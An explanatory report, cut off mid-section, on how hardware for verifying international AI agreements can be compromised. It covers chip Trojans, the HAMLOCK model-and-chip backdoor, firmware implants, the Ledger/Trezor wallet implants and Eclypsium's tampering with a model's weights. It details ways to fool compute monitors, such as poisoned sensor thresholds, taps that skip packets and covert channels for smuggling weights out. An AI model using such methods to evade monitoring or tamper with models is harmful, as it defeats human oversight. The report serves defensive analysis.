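# Supply-chain tampering and malicious firmware in AI verification hardware: supplier vetting, open designs and teardowns

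## What verification hardware does and why neither side can simply trust it

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) might limit the size of the models that its members train, or require safety tests before a large model goes into wide use. Each member would want evidence that the others comply, because a state that holds back alone may fall behind. Many proposals would gather that evidence from the computers. The largest models need thousands of specialised chips running for months, and inspectors can count these chips, film them and attach instruments to them, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm in secret. *Verification hardware* means any device or chip feature used to check whether a party keeps to the agreed rules. Like other electronics, it passes through many hands before use, and somebody along the way may have altered it. Nuclear arms control has faced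 the same problem since about 1990.

The *prover* is the party whose compliance is in question, and the *verifier* is the party that checks it. Texts on nuclear arms control usually call them the host and the monitoring party. Some agreements would put each state in both roles at once, as Harack, Trager and colleagues pointed out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025).

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sorted the ways of checking large-scale AI work into six layers. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The other three rely on hardware: security features inside the AI chips, network taps that read the data passing between machines, and analog sensors that take measurements such as power draw. A complete version of any one layer could in principle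 verify compliance by itself, so using several gives redundancy, but only if they fail independently. A supplier who makes parts for both the taps and the sensors could compromise both layers at once.

### How a chip is made and what runs on it

Engineers first describe what a chip's circuit should do in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. Software turns this description into a *netlist*, a list of the chip's gates (its elementary logic circuits) and their connections. Further software turns the netlist into a *layout*, a geometric drawing of every shape on every layer of the chip. The design firm sends the layout to a foundry, a factory that builds up those shapes on a wafer of silicon. Foundries name each manufacturing generation, or *process node*, by a length such as 130 nm, and smaller nodes fit more and finer transistors on a chip. A packaging plant,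 often in another country, cuts the wafer into single chips, encloses each one in a case with electrical contacts and tests it. An assembler then solders the chip to a circuit board beside memory, power regulators and many minor parts. Someone can insert a hardware Trojan, a deliberate hidden change to a circuit, at any of these stages.

The finished board still needs *firmware*, the low-level software stored in a device to start it up and run its parts. Manufacturers often write the first piece of firmware permanently into the chip, so nobody can overwrite it later, even to repair it.

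To check firmware, an inspector can compare its *hash* with the hash of an agreed version. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and constructing a second file with the same hash is infeasible in practice. The comparison is reliable only if the component that computes the hash is reliable. In a well-designed device, that component is, or depends on, the *root of trust*, a small part that underpins the device's other security claims and usually holds a secret key. The device uses the key to sign its reports, including attestations of which firmware and software it is running. Anyone who copies the key can sign false reports that look exactly like real ones.

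### Four kinds of device

Security features inside the AI chip have access to the most information. *Secure boot* is meant to stop a chip from starting with any firmware or operating system that lacks an approved signature. *Confidential Computing* lets several parties feed encrypted data to one program that all of them have read, and releases only the result. Baker and colleagues argue that a chip with these two features could sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add reports of a chip's location, reports of how many chips work together in a cluster, and offline licensing, under which a chip stops working unless it receives a fresh permit. A chip with a hidden alteration could sign a certificate for work it never did, or run a forbidden job without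 issuing a certificate. It also has direct access to the prover's most valuable secret, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify theft of the chip's private key as the main danger for location reports, since a thief could then make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Network taps sit outside the AI chips and read the traffic on the cables. Links between individual AI chips carry terabytes per second over proprietary connections, which makes them very hard to tap. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to tap but reveal less. Even at that rate, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it has to sample the traffic or process it on the spot. A tap could be rigged to leave incriminating traffic out of the sample,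 or to secretly keep a copy of what it reads.

Analog sensors record a chip's power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, and the verifier infers from these what the chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The method builds a profile of the declared work and flags whatever departs from it. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, even when the training ran under one of five disguises. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest operation.

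The same experiment shows how a sensor can fail silently. Kimpson slipped 18 windows of training into the 340 windows of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. Detection fell to zero for one run in which training shared the chip with permitted work, and the monitor still raised no alarm on honest operation. Testing the monitor on undisguised training did not expose the fault, because it still flagged more than 99.66% of that training. The probe was sound throughout and only the reference data was bad, but a sensor built with a slightly wrong threshold would behave the same way and pass a reasonable acceptance test.

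Sealed enclosures are the fourth kind. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it talks to. If someone has disabled the detector, the verifier will find an intact enclosure around altered contents. The seal also can't reveal tampering that happened before the enclosure was closed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, therefore calls for stronger supply chains to prevent anyone from manipulating chips before they go into a secure enclosure. The prover has a different worry, because it would be installing boxes that can destroy its chips.

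False alarms would matter as well as missed violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on methods including tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these do not give enough assurance, AI hardware must be powered off and stay off under continual verification. Under such a rule, a device rigged to produce doubtful readings could force a rival's data centre to shut down.

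### One network tap, two fears

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a tap for the point where a data centre's internal network meets the outside world. In their main example, it sits just inside the point where the outer encryption ends, so customers' questions and the model's answers pass through it in readable form. The tap sends the verifier only a hash of each group of data packets, and the prover has to store the originals. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and demands the matching data, which goes to a separate secured facility that reruns the work and checks whether the record is true. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges catch at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For one false record in a thousand, 3,200 challenges give about a 96% chance.

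The arithmetic is valid only if the tap hashes everything. If the prover rigged it to ignore packets that carry a certain mark, every hash the verifier holds would still match a true record and every rerun would succeed. No number of challenges would expose the hidden traffic, because the tap never hashed it.

To the prover, the same device is a machine built for a rival government and placed where company and state secrets pass unencrypted. It might contain a radio, or encode a message by very slightly varying the timing of its hashes. Even a low-bandwidth leak can do harm. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover itself could smuggle out roughly 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of one) through small unverifiable variations in a model's answers. Across 200,000 chips at full load, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three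 days.

In nuclear arms control, *authentication* is the process by which the verifier gains confidence that a device reports the truth. *Certification* is the process by which the prover gains confidence that the device leaks no secrets and is safe to install. Either process is manageable alone, but the two conflict because anyone who can open a device to inspect it can also alter it.

Suppose the verifier builds the tap and ships it to the prover, whose engineers open it in their own laboratory, find nothing wrong and certify it for installation. The verifier must now rely on a tap that its rival has had in private for a week, so it will want to inspect the tap again. The prover would then lose its own assurance, and the two sides cannot both have the final inspection they want.

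Baker and colleagues list measures for both sides. Provers could scan the devices, tear down a random sample and oversee the manufacturing. Verifiers could use supply chains they trust and put the devices in enclosures that reveal tampering. These measures partly conflict, because a verifier may trust a factory for being in its own country, which is where the prover would most want observers. Cankaya and colleagues instead design the tap so that no processor in it needs the trust of both sides.

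### Why ordinary commercial security falls short

Confidential Computing exists largely for customers who run sensitive work on computers they don't own, such as a bank that rents cloud servers but may distrust the cloud company. The bank still trusts the chip's vendor, who normally decides which firmware carries a valid signature. In an agreement between rival states, the verifier can't assume the vendor is honest. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which a government orders the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user to work together against the verifier. Several of the security specialists they interviewed said this differs from the threats they usually plan for. Hardware research often assumes a dishonest factory and an honest designer. If the designer is dishonest, showing that a chip matches its drawings is not enough, because the drawings may contain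 the backdoor.

Security hardware has a mixed record even when nobody in the supply chain is hostile. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that held a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found during 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's Confidential Computing and root-of-trust technologies. Flaws in the silicon usually cannot be patched. Replacing four million AI chips, roughly Nvidia's 2023 shipments, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

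How hard the hardware is to secure therefore depends largely on who buys and operates it. The hardest case is *prover-owned* hardware from suppliers the verifier distrusts, which will usually include AI chips with built-in verification features. *Verifier-owned* hardware is easier for the verifier to secure. The verifier can buy from suppliers it trusts, or run the same computation on devices from several suppliers and compare the results, which would expose a backdoor unless the suppliers had coordinated. It can also keep the prover away from the device. Kimpson's experiment assumes that the verifier owns the current probe and that the operator cannot touch it.

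Having the verifier own the hardware solves only the authentication half of the problem, and in some ways it makes certification harder, because the prover must admit a foreign device to its own building. A current probe poses less risk because the coil around the cable is little more than wire, although the instrument that digitises its signal has chips and firmware. Separate analysis clusters make responsibilities easier to divide, since the verifier can supply and guard the machines while the prover controls every connection that leaves the room. Small margins of error might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices, too many to build by hand while both delegations watch.

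### How mature the devices are in late 2026

Chip features are the most commercially advanced form of verification hardware. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced some form of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of these products in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect the current versions to be hackable, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts they would keep secrets from every state.

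Analog sensing has the most recent results. Besides the current-probe experiment, Kimpson describes two studies from 2026 with methods that used different signals to distinguish training from other work, with 97% and 98% accuracy. Both methods did worse against some disguises they had not been fitted to, and detection fell to 43% in one case. A second test in one of the studies recovered most of the loss. All of these results come from laboratory experiments. Kimpson used a single chip and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and did not test an operator who tunes the disguise to evade the detector.

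Cankaya and colleagues have designed a network tap and simulated it in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They write that "empirical validation of the setup is still required", but they point to existing equipment that does similar work at full speed, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. For enclosures, they cite TamperSec, a project that aims to protect AI hardware against physical tampering. Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that one version of the secure processor and its enclosure could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips.

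Forecasts differ widely. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified in 2025 but could be after five years of serious effort. For verification hardware that could serve between states, estimates from the experts behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes on-site inspection as deployable now, but the survey repeats an earlier judgement by Brundage and colleagues that the highest level of assurance, which would include destructive testing of hardware samples, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

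## How chips and circuit boards are altered before delivery

Many companies would help make or deliver a network tap for an AI data centre, from the firms that license out parts of the chip design to the carriers and resellers that handle the finished device. A change made early in this chain reaches more copies and is harder to detect, while a later one needs fewer people and can target a single device. Most public knowledge of altered chips comes from researchers who altered them themselves, but the well-documented real cases involve finished devices on their way to customers.

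### Licensed circuit blocks

Most firms license some of a chip's circuitry as ready-made blocks instead of designing every part themselves. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors*, one processor can contain blocks from suppliers the buyer never deals with directly. A supplier usually delivers a block as code in a hardware description language, and one engineer there could add a hidden function if colleagues review the code only lightly. That engineer will rarely know which products will use the block, so the function has to stay inactive in most of them.

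A hardware Trojan usually has a *trigger*, which waits for a condition such as a particular input, and a *payload*, which does the damage once that condition occurs. In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) present a chatbot that helps engineers check chip designs. To demonstrate it, they hid a Trojan in an S-box, a small block that replaces one byte with another inside AES, a widely used encryption method. The S-box works correctly until the trigger circuit detects three particular bytes arriving in order. The payload then sends the secret key out through a status light's output, one bit per clock cycle for eight cycles.

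### Why testing misses a Trojan

Ordinary tests check that a chip does what its specification requires, but they are much worse at showing that it does nothing else. In the VeriChat example, three random bytes have a 1 in 256³ chance of matching the trigger, or 1 in 2^24 (about 17 million). Over *n* random cycles, the chance of firing the trigger at least once is 1 − (1 − 2^−24)^*n*, or about 6% for a million cycles. Even if the trigger fired, the tester would have to be watching the status light during the right eight cycles and realise that its flicker matched the key.

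A finished chip can run far more tests than that. At a billion cycles a second, the 50 million needed for a 95% chance take a twentieth of a second. But an attacker can easily lengthen the trigger. An eight-byte trigger has 2^64 possible values, and at a billion tests a second the average wait for a match is about 585 years. Each additional byte multiplies that wait by 256 and adds only a few gates to the attacker's circuit.

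Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes temporal triggers, which fire after a set number of operations, regardless of the input. A 56-bit counter that advances a billion times a second takes more than two years to fill, so an acceptance test lasting a few weeks would end long before the trigger fired. Restarting the device would reset a simple counter, but not one that keeps its count in permanent memory.

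A dishonest prover could easily deliver a trigger to verification hardware, because it supplies all the traffic that a tap reads and schedules the work whose power draw a sensor measures. It could hide the trigger in normal operation and have the payload make the tap skip certain packets. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, no number of random challenges would expose that failure.

Testers do much better when they can read the design. VeriChat's tools counted the memory elements in the S-box and found seven that a plain one would not need. The chatbot then generated a test that fed in the exact three bytes, which it could read in the source code. A formal check, which searches mathematically for any input that breaks a stated rule, also showed that the key could leak. But as Help Net Security points out, the team had planted the Trojan itself, so the result is weak evidence that the tools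 would find an unfamiliar one. Buyers also can't always read the designs they license, because some suppliers encrypt them to prevent copying.

### Design tools

Design software handles the whole chip, whereas a block supplier sees only its own part. The netlist it produces may contain billions of gates, and nobody reads it line by line. A programmer at the software company could in principle make the tool add gates to designs of a certain kind. An intruder on the design firm's servers could alter a single installed copy in the same way. Firms normally use another program to compare the netlist with the original description, so the attacker would also have to keep that program from detecting the added gates. If a different company makes the checking program, the attacker would probably need an accomplice there.

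Design tools are particularly important for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures by loading a file. An FPGA is a likely choice for a tap or sensor built in the thousands, since a custom chip is expensive to develop. The foundry makes the FPGA blank and may not know what it will be used for, so a targeted change is difficult at that stage. The greater risk is in the software that produces the configuration file. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a malicious toolchain could tamper with an AI model while assigning its weights to the chip's memory. Vendors typically encrypt the configuration file, so an inspector who receives the finished device cannot easily recover the circuit from it.

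### The foundry

The foundry receives the chip's complete layout and prints each layer through a patterned plate called a mask. Altering a mask alters every chip printed with it. One engineer with access to the layout files might manage a tiny change, but would first have to find the right circuit among millions of shapes. A larger change might need help from the staff who measure the wafers. A government that controls the foundry could assign a team to the job. The design firm's software checks would not catch the change, because they examine the files the firm sent and the foundry makes the change afterwards.

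*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to alter a circuit without adding transistors or wires. Foundries add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. The team showed that changing the type of dopant in existing transistors can hold a gate's output permanently at 0 or 1.

They applied the method to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, but did not manufacture an altered processor. The generator is supposed to produce unpredictable 128-bit numbers. In the altered version, most of the internal values that should vary were constants known to the attacker, who could choose how many unknown bits remained. With 32 unknown bits, there are only about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. The output still passed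 a standard set of statistical tests for randomness, and the generator passed its built-in self-test.

This Trojan is always active and needs no trigger, because its effect is invisible to anyone who doesn't know the constants. If a monitoring device used such a generator to create its signing key, the attacker could search the short list of possible keys and then sign false reports, even while the device kept measuring correctly.

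Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, built a Trojan with an unusual trigger that relies on the continuously varying voltages digital circuits treat as 0s and 1s. The trigger uses a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a nearby wire switches, the capacitor gains a little charge, which then slowly leaks away. Ordinary programs switch the wire too seldom to fill the capacitor, but a program written for the purpose can switch it rapidly until the capacitor fills. The payload then changes a stored bit that controls the processor's privileges, which gives an ordinary user's program control of the machine.

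The team manufactured a working processor containing the A2 Trojan. The attack worked, and a varied set of ordinary test programs did not trigger it. The Trojan's logic can take up as little space as one gate. Digital simulation would be a poor way to find it, even with the altered layout, because the simulator would have to model the gradual build-up of charge. Some kinds of imaging can reveal the physical traces that both A2 and the dopant changes leave in the silicon.

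There is much less evidence of deliberate Trojans in commercial chips. Amgain and colleagues cite documented backdoors in a military-grade FPGA and in secure boot modules. Skorobogatov and Woods reported the FPGA case in 2012, but the manufacturer denied designing a security bypass into the chip. An undocumented way into a chip may be a test feature that engineers left in place. Amgain and colleagues also acknowledge that incidents in AI accelerators have not been widely observed. The scarcity of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because a successful Trojan would rarely be discovered.

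### A Trojan split between a model and its chip

Amgain and colleagues built HAMLOCK, an attack that needs both a doctored AI model and a doctored chip. A conventional backdoor in an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, is entirely in the model's weights. The model works normally until a picture contains a certain mark, such as a small red square, then gives the attacker's chosen answer. Screening programs can look for marks that change the answer.

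In HAMLOCK, the attacker adjusts at most three neurons, the model's elementary computing units, so that the mark makes them produce unusually high values without changing the model's own answer. The rest of the Trojan is on the chip, where one small circuit checks one or a few bits of those values. When the values are high enough, another circuit adds a large number to the score of the attacker's preferred category.

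Help Net Security reports that the simplest version of the attack made the model misclassify every marked image in all four test collections, and a version that spread the signal over several neurons succeeded about 95% of the time. Without the altered chip, the model misclassified fewer than 1% of the marked images. Two well-known screening programs, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, did not flag the model. The added circuits increased the chip's area by at most about 0.1% in a 45 nm process.

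Amgain and colleagues ran no hardware detection tests, so their claim that nobody could detect the circuits rests on argument. They reasoned that a neural network has too many possible inputs for logic testing, and that the extra power draw would be hidden by normal differences between chips. This is plausible for most of the designs. But in one of the three, the version with several neurons raised power use by a few percent, which a careful comparison with a clean chip might detect.

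The study covers specialised chips for small devices and excludes general-purpose processors such as data-centre GPUs, so it is more relevant to sensors than to the AI chips they would monitor. Suppose a sensor used a small neural network to distinguish training from permitted work, and its chip had been altered to respond to a faint pattern in the power draw. The prover could add that pattern to a forbidden training run, and the sensor would classify the run as permitted. The verifier would not find the fault by examining the network's weights or running the network on its own computers. The attacker would need to know the weights and alter the chip. In both scenarios that Amgain and colleagues consider, the customer gives the model to the manufacturer, so the manufacturer could do both.

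Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, told Help Net Security that a defence could combine inspecting the finished silicon with monitoring the model's internal behaviour during use. He also expects the trigger mechanism to work in language models running on specialised chips, although the published tests cover only image classifiers.

### Packaging and board assembly

A packaging plant handles finished silicon, so altering the circuit is no longer practical. Workers there could substitute a different chip or enclose a second one in the same case. This might take only a few people on the packaging line and in final testing, since the testers would have to pass a part that differs from the rest. If the plant also loads secret keys into the chips, one person with access to the keys could copy them. Someone with the copies could then forge the device's signed reports without physically altering the device.

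At board assembly, an attacker can add a component or replace one with a lookalike. The person who programs the placement machines could do it with help from whoever inspects the finished boards, or a manager could order it. A malicious part between a sensor and the processor that signs its readings could change the readings before they are signed, so false readings would carry valid signatures. A part with a radio could send the prover's data to an outsider. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that spies had planted chips on server boards during manufacture, but the companies involved denied it and the report remains disputed.

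Replacing a component has worked in practice. *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant* (Grand, 2026) reviews a case involving Trezor hardware wallets, small devices that store the secret keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. Someone had taken genuine wallets, replaced the locked main microcontroller with an unlocked one, and loaded it with malicious code. The wallets then chose each owner's secret from a list prepared in advance instead of generating it randomly. Replacing the chip took some soldering, and the effect resembles that of Becker and colleagues' altered random number generator.

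### Interception in transit

An attacker can tamper with a device during shipping without help from anyone at the manufacturer. In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published documents about this practice at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the former contractor Edward Snowden had given him. In an internal text from 2010, an NSA official described how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers bound for the agency's targets. They took the equipment to a secret location, installed implants that would contact the agency, then repacked the equipment and sent it on. The official wrote that one of these implants had made contact after several months. A photograph showed staff opening a box from Cisco, a maker of network equipment.

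The account comes from the agency that did the work, so it is strong evidence that state interception happens, but not of how often. The operation needed access to the shipment and a workshop with skilled technicians, which suggests a small team. That team also knew from the shipping address whose equipment it was altering. A network tap shipped to a known data centre would be just as easy to pick out, whether the agency intercepting it worked for one of the parties or for a third state that wanted the prover's data.

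### The implants in Ledger and Trezor wallets

Hardware wallets have much in common with verification hardware. A wallet is a small closed device with a secure chip that protects a secret, and its owner has no easy way to check what else is inside. During setup, the wallet shows a recovery phrase, often 24 words long. Anyone with the phrase can rebuild the keys on another device and take the money, unless the owner has also set a passphrase.

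In October 2026, customers in Southeast Asia began to report that someone had emptied their Ledger cryptocurrency wallets. Ledger, a French company, traced the confirmed cases to devices sold by CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller. According to The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units as MediaMarkt suspends sales* (2026), Ledger's security team found that an implant captured the recovery phrase during setup and sent it over the mobile network. The implant did not alter the secure chip, operating system, transactions or signatures.

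Grand, an independent hardware specialist, had taken apart an earlier implant in a Ledger Nano X. The implant consisted of a microcontroller, a mobile modem, an embedded SIM and a hand-wound antenna. The attacker had fitted a smaller battery to make room and altered the charge gauge so that it always read full. The microcontroller monitored the connection between the secure chip and the screen, compared the signals with stored shapes of the letters a to z, and passed the text to the modem.

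The wallets' own security check did not detect the tampering. Mark Karpelès, the former head of the failed cryptocurrency exchange Mt. Gox, bought a tampered Ledger in Malaysia. He said that it arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed Ledger's authenticity test, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026). The test uses cryptography to confirm that the secure chip is genuine, and this one was. According to FrenchWeb's *LEDGER*, Ledger acknowledges in its documentation that the test cannot detect some added implants when the original chip is intact. Attestation in a monitoring device would have the same limitation, because a root of trust can authenticate itself and the firmware it measures but cannot detect an extra board beside it.

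Trezor's case followed within weeks. On 9 October, the Czech company removed CryptoBilis from its list of resellers as a precaution. Its chief commercial officer told resellers in a letter, which The Block reported on 13 October, that there was "not a single piece of evidence" that anyone had compromised its devices. On 28 October, a customer in Indonesia reported an extra circuit board inside his Trezor Safe 5. He had noticed a difference in weight, but Trezor advises owners not to weigh or open their wallets because small differences can have innocent causes, according to Help Net Security's *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant* (2026).

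By mid-November, Trezor had confirmed implants in three Safe 5 wallets, one by laboratory examination and two from their owners' photographs. The owners had bought them between 20 August and 23 September, so the tampered devices were already in circulation when the company gave its reassurance. Clubic's *Des circuits espions découverts dans des portefeuilles crypto Trezor* reports that the implanted board sat between the wallet's main board and its screen, and recorded what the owner saw and typed. It encrypted the captured phrases before sending them, and stored them to send later if it had no signal. As in the Ledger devices, the attackers left the original firmware and secure chip unchanged. On 11 November, Trezor released new firmware that it says stops the known implants from capturing anything, even though they remain inside the wallets. Phrases the attackers had already collected stayed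 compromised.

The number of people involved depends partly on how the implants got into the shops. Ledger says the attackers acquired genuine devices, added custom-built components and put them back into reseller channels, an account repeated in The Block's *Ledger expands hardware hack investigation to Germany, UAE as new cases emerge* (2026). If they did it by returning goods to shops, they needed no insider. But Tom's Hardware's *Store-bought hardware crypto wallets had secret chips installed* reported in October that most of the tampered wallets found so far were new units rather than returns. That would suggest the involvement of someone with access to stock at a reseller or distributor. Neither manufacturer has publicly settled the question.

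The operation also seems to have grown more professional. According to Tom's Hardware, Karpelès wrote on his blog that earlier implants were handmade and the latest ones looked manufactured to order. In December, he said similarities among three main variants suggested one attacker or several related ones, but neither company has confirmed this, according to Coin Insider's *Karpelès Links Ledger and Trezor Implants to Possible Attacker*. The blockchain analysis firm Bitquery attributes thefts of about $102 million from 335 wallets in Southeast Asia to the campaign. Ledger has not confirmed any total, and Trezor knows of no customer who lost money.

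By 18 November, Ledger was also investigating tampered devices in Berlin and Dubai, and had identified an incident in Southeast Asia involving its newer Nano Gen5. That model has a sealed one-piece case, which Grand lists as a feature meant to make tampering evident. This incident alone does not show how the attackers dealt with the seal, or whether they left visible damage that the buyer missed.

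Ledger had once played down the threat from implants. When researchers at a conference demonstrated one that pressed a wallet's confirmation button by radio, the company called the attack "quite unpractical" and said a motivated attacker would use something more efficient, such as a camera to watch the owner enter the PIN. The 2026 implants, hidden inside the case, served much the same purpose as such a camera.

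The tampered wallets also went undetected for a long time. Coin Insider reports that the Nano X that Grand examined came from an online shop in Thailand in August 2025 and that he alerted Ledger in March 2026. The public learned of the tampering that October, when thieves emptied hundreds of wallets within a short period and the victims compared their experiences. If a tampered network tap secretly copied data or left packets out of its record, its users would have no such visible theft to alert them.

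## Malicious firmware and how far it can be detected

The people who tampered with the Ledger and Trezor wallets added hardware and left the original firmware alone. Other attackers change only the firmware. This is usually cheaper than altering a chip, because one malicious file works on every device of the same model and the attacker may never have to touch the device. An attacker who still has access can also restore the original file before an inspection, but can't remove a transistor added to a chip.

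### Where the firmware sits

A monitoring device or an AI server contains several separate pieces of firmware, often from different companies.

| Place | Normal job | What a malicious version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Holds the first code a chip runs, fixed during manufacture | Let unapproved firmware start |
| Bootloader | Prepares the device and loads its operating system | Change the operating system as it loads |
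| FPGA configuration | Sets the circuit inside a configurable chip | Make a tap skip certain packets |
| Management controller | Lets administrators run a server remotely | Change the server's memory or reinstall malicious code |
| Data-processing unit | Takes over network traffic and encryption for a server | Copy or alter data on its way to the AI chips |
| Sensor calibration | Converts raw signals into readings and alarms | Shift a reading or an alarm threshold |

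Calibration is data, so a check that covers only program files will miss a change to it. In Kimpson's experiment with the current probe, bad reference data alone hid prohibited training.

The management controller is a small computer on the server's main board, with its own processor, memory and storage. It runs whenever the server has mains power, even if the server is off. Moore (2026) showed in *Lights Out*, a conference talk on these controllers, that some of them can read and write the server's memory without any help from software on the server. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks does not change the controller's firmware. Parts such as network cards and power supplies share an internal connection with the controller, and Moore found no authentication on it, so a counterfeit part could send the controller malicious data.

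These controllers have many flaws. Moore used AI models to help analyse 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and reported 123 confirmed findings. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026) lists controllers from HPE, Dell and Supermicro among the affected products, along with OpenBMC, whose source code is public. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits for them.

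### Three ways in

An attacker at the factory can add malicious code before the manufacturer signs the firmware. In February 2026, the Russian security company Kaspersky described Keenadu, a backdoor in the firmware of Android tablets from several brands. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one Alldocube model's firmware contained the backdoor as early as August 2023, and that all the infected files carried valid digital signatures. Someone had linked a malicious library into the firmware during the build, according to Help Net Security's *Firmware-level Android backdoor found on tablets from multiple manufacturers*. InCyber (2026) reports that Kaspersky counted more than 13,700 infected tablets and thought the suppliers might not have known about the backdoor. If so, the companies probably signed it as part of their normal release process.

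A signed update can put the same kind of code on a device that was clean when it arrived. In several cases, Keenadu reached tablets through an over-the-air update. A valid signature shows only that someone with the key approved the file. In an agreement between rival states, the signer might be a vendor whose government has ordered it to sign a special version for a few devices. A thief with a copy of the key could also sign such a version without the vendor's knowledge.

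The third way in is to exploit a flaw while the device is in service. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), documents such an attack on Cisco firewalls, which sit at the edge of a network much as a tap in a data centre might. RayInitiator is a bootkit, malicious code that takes control while a device is starting up, and it survived restarts and firmware upgrades. It loaded a second program, LINE VIPER, which could record network traffic, keep those recordings out of the list that administrators see, and suppress selected log entries. The firewalls the NCSC examined were running fully patched firmware. The attackers customised their code for each victim, so the NCSC could not publish a common hash for other owners to search for.

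In April 2026, the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described Firestarter, another backdoor on Cisco firewalls that survives firmware patches. CISA discovered it on a federal agency's device after network monitoring showed suspicious connections, CyberScoop reports. CISA then told other federal bodies to submit copies of their firewalls' memory for analysis and to hard-reset the devices, according to SecurityWeek (2026). The first sign of the backdoor was therefore in traffic that the firewall's owner could monitor from outside the device. A verifier may be unable to monitor the traffic around a tap installed in a rival's building.

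### Eclypsium's attack on an AI server

In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated that an attacker can use a server's secondary processors to change what an AI model tells its users. CNN's report, which Scripps News carried, describes the work in general terms. The researchers tampered remotely with the model's weights on an Nvidia platform, and the model then gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

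The attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches the server's data-processing unit or management controller, and certain security settings must be off. Nvidia replied that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. It also said that strong memory access protections block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effect depends on how the operator configures them. Two independent specialists found the research credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as others that use direct memory access, in which a component reads or writes a computer's memory without going through the main processor.

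Secure boot did not necessarily keep intruders out of the data-processing unit either. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, by Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael, describes a way to bypass secure boot on Nvidia's BlueField-3. They used the bypass to build what they call the first known bootkit for such a unit, and from there attacked the memory of the server behind it.

Nvidia's reply is reasonable for a customer who configures the server well and keeps outsiders off the management network. It is less reassuring for a verifier, because the prover runs that network and chooses the settings. A dishonest prover could load an approved model, let the verifier check the file's hash, and then change the weights in memory without altering the file on disk, so the hash would still match.

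### How the standard checks work

Secure boot checks each piece of firmware before running it. The boot ROM holds a public key, or the hash of one. When the chip powers on, the ROM code reads the bootloader, checks its signature with that key and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then checks the next piece in the same way, and so on up to the operating system. The NCSC saw the RayInitiator implant only on Cisco models without secure boot, which date from 2012. Even on those, upgrading could expose it. NCSC New Zealand's *Multiple vulnerabilities affecting Cisco ASA devices* told owners to look for a "Bootloader verification failed" message at the first start after the upgrade.

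Measurement records what ran, whether or not anyone had approved it. Before each component starts, the one already running computes the new component's hash, *h*, and adds it to a running value *R* in a protected register:

*R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old) ‖ *h*)

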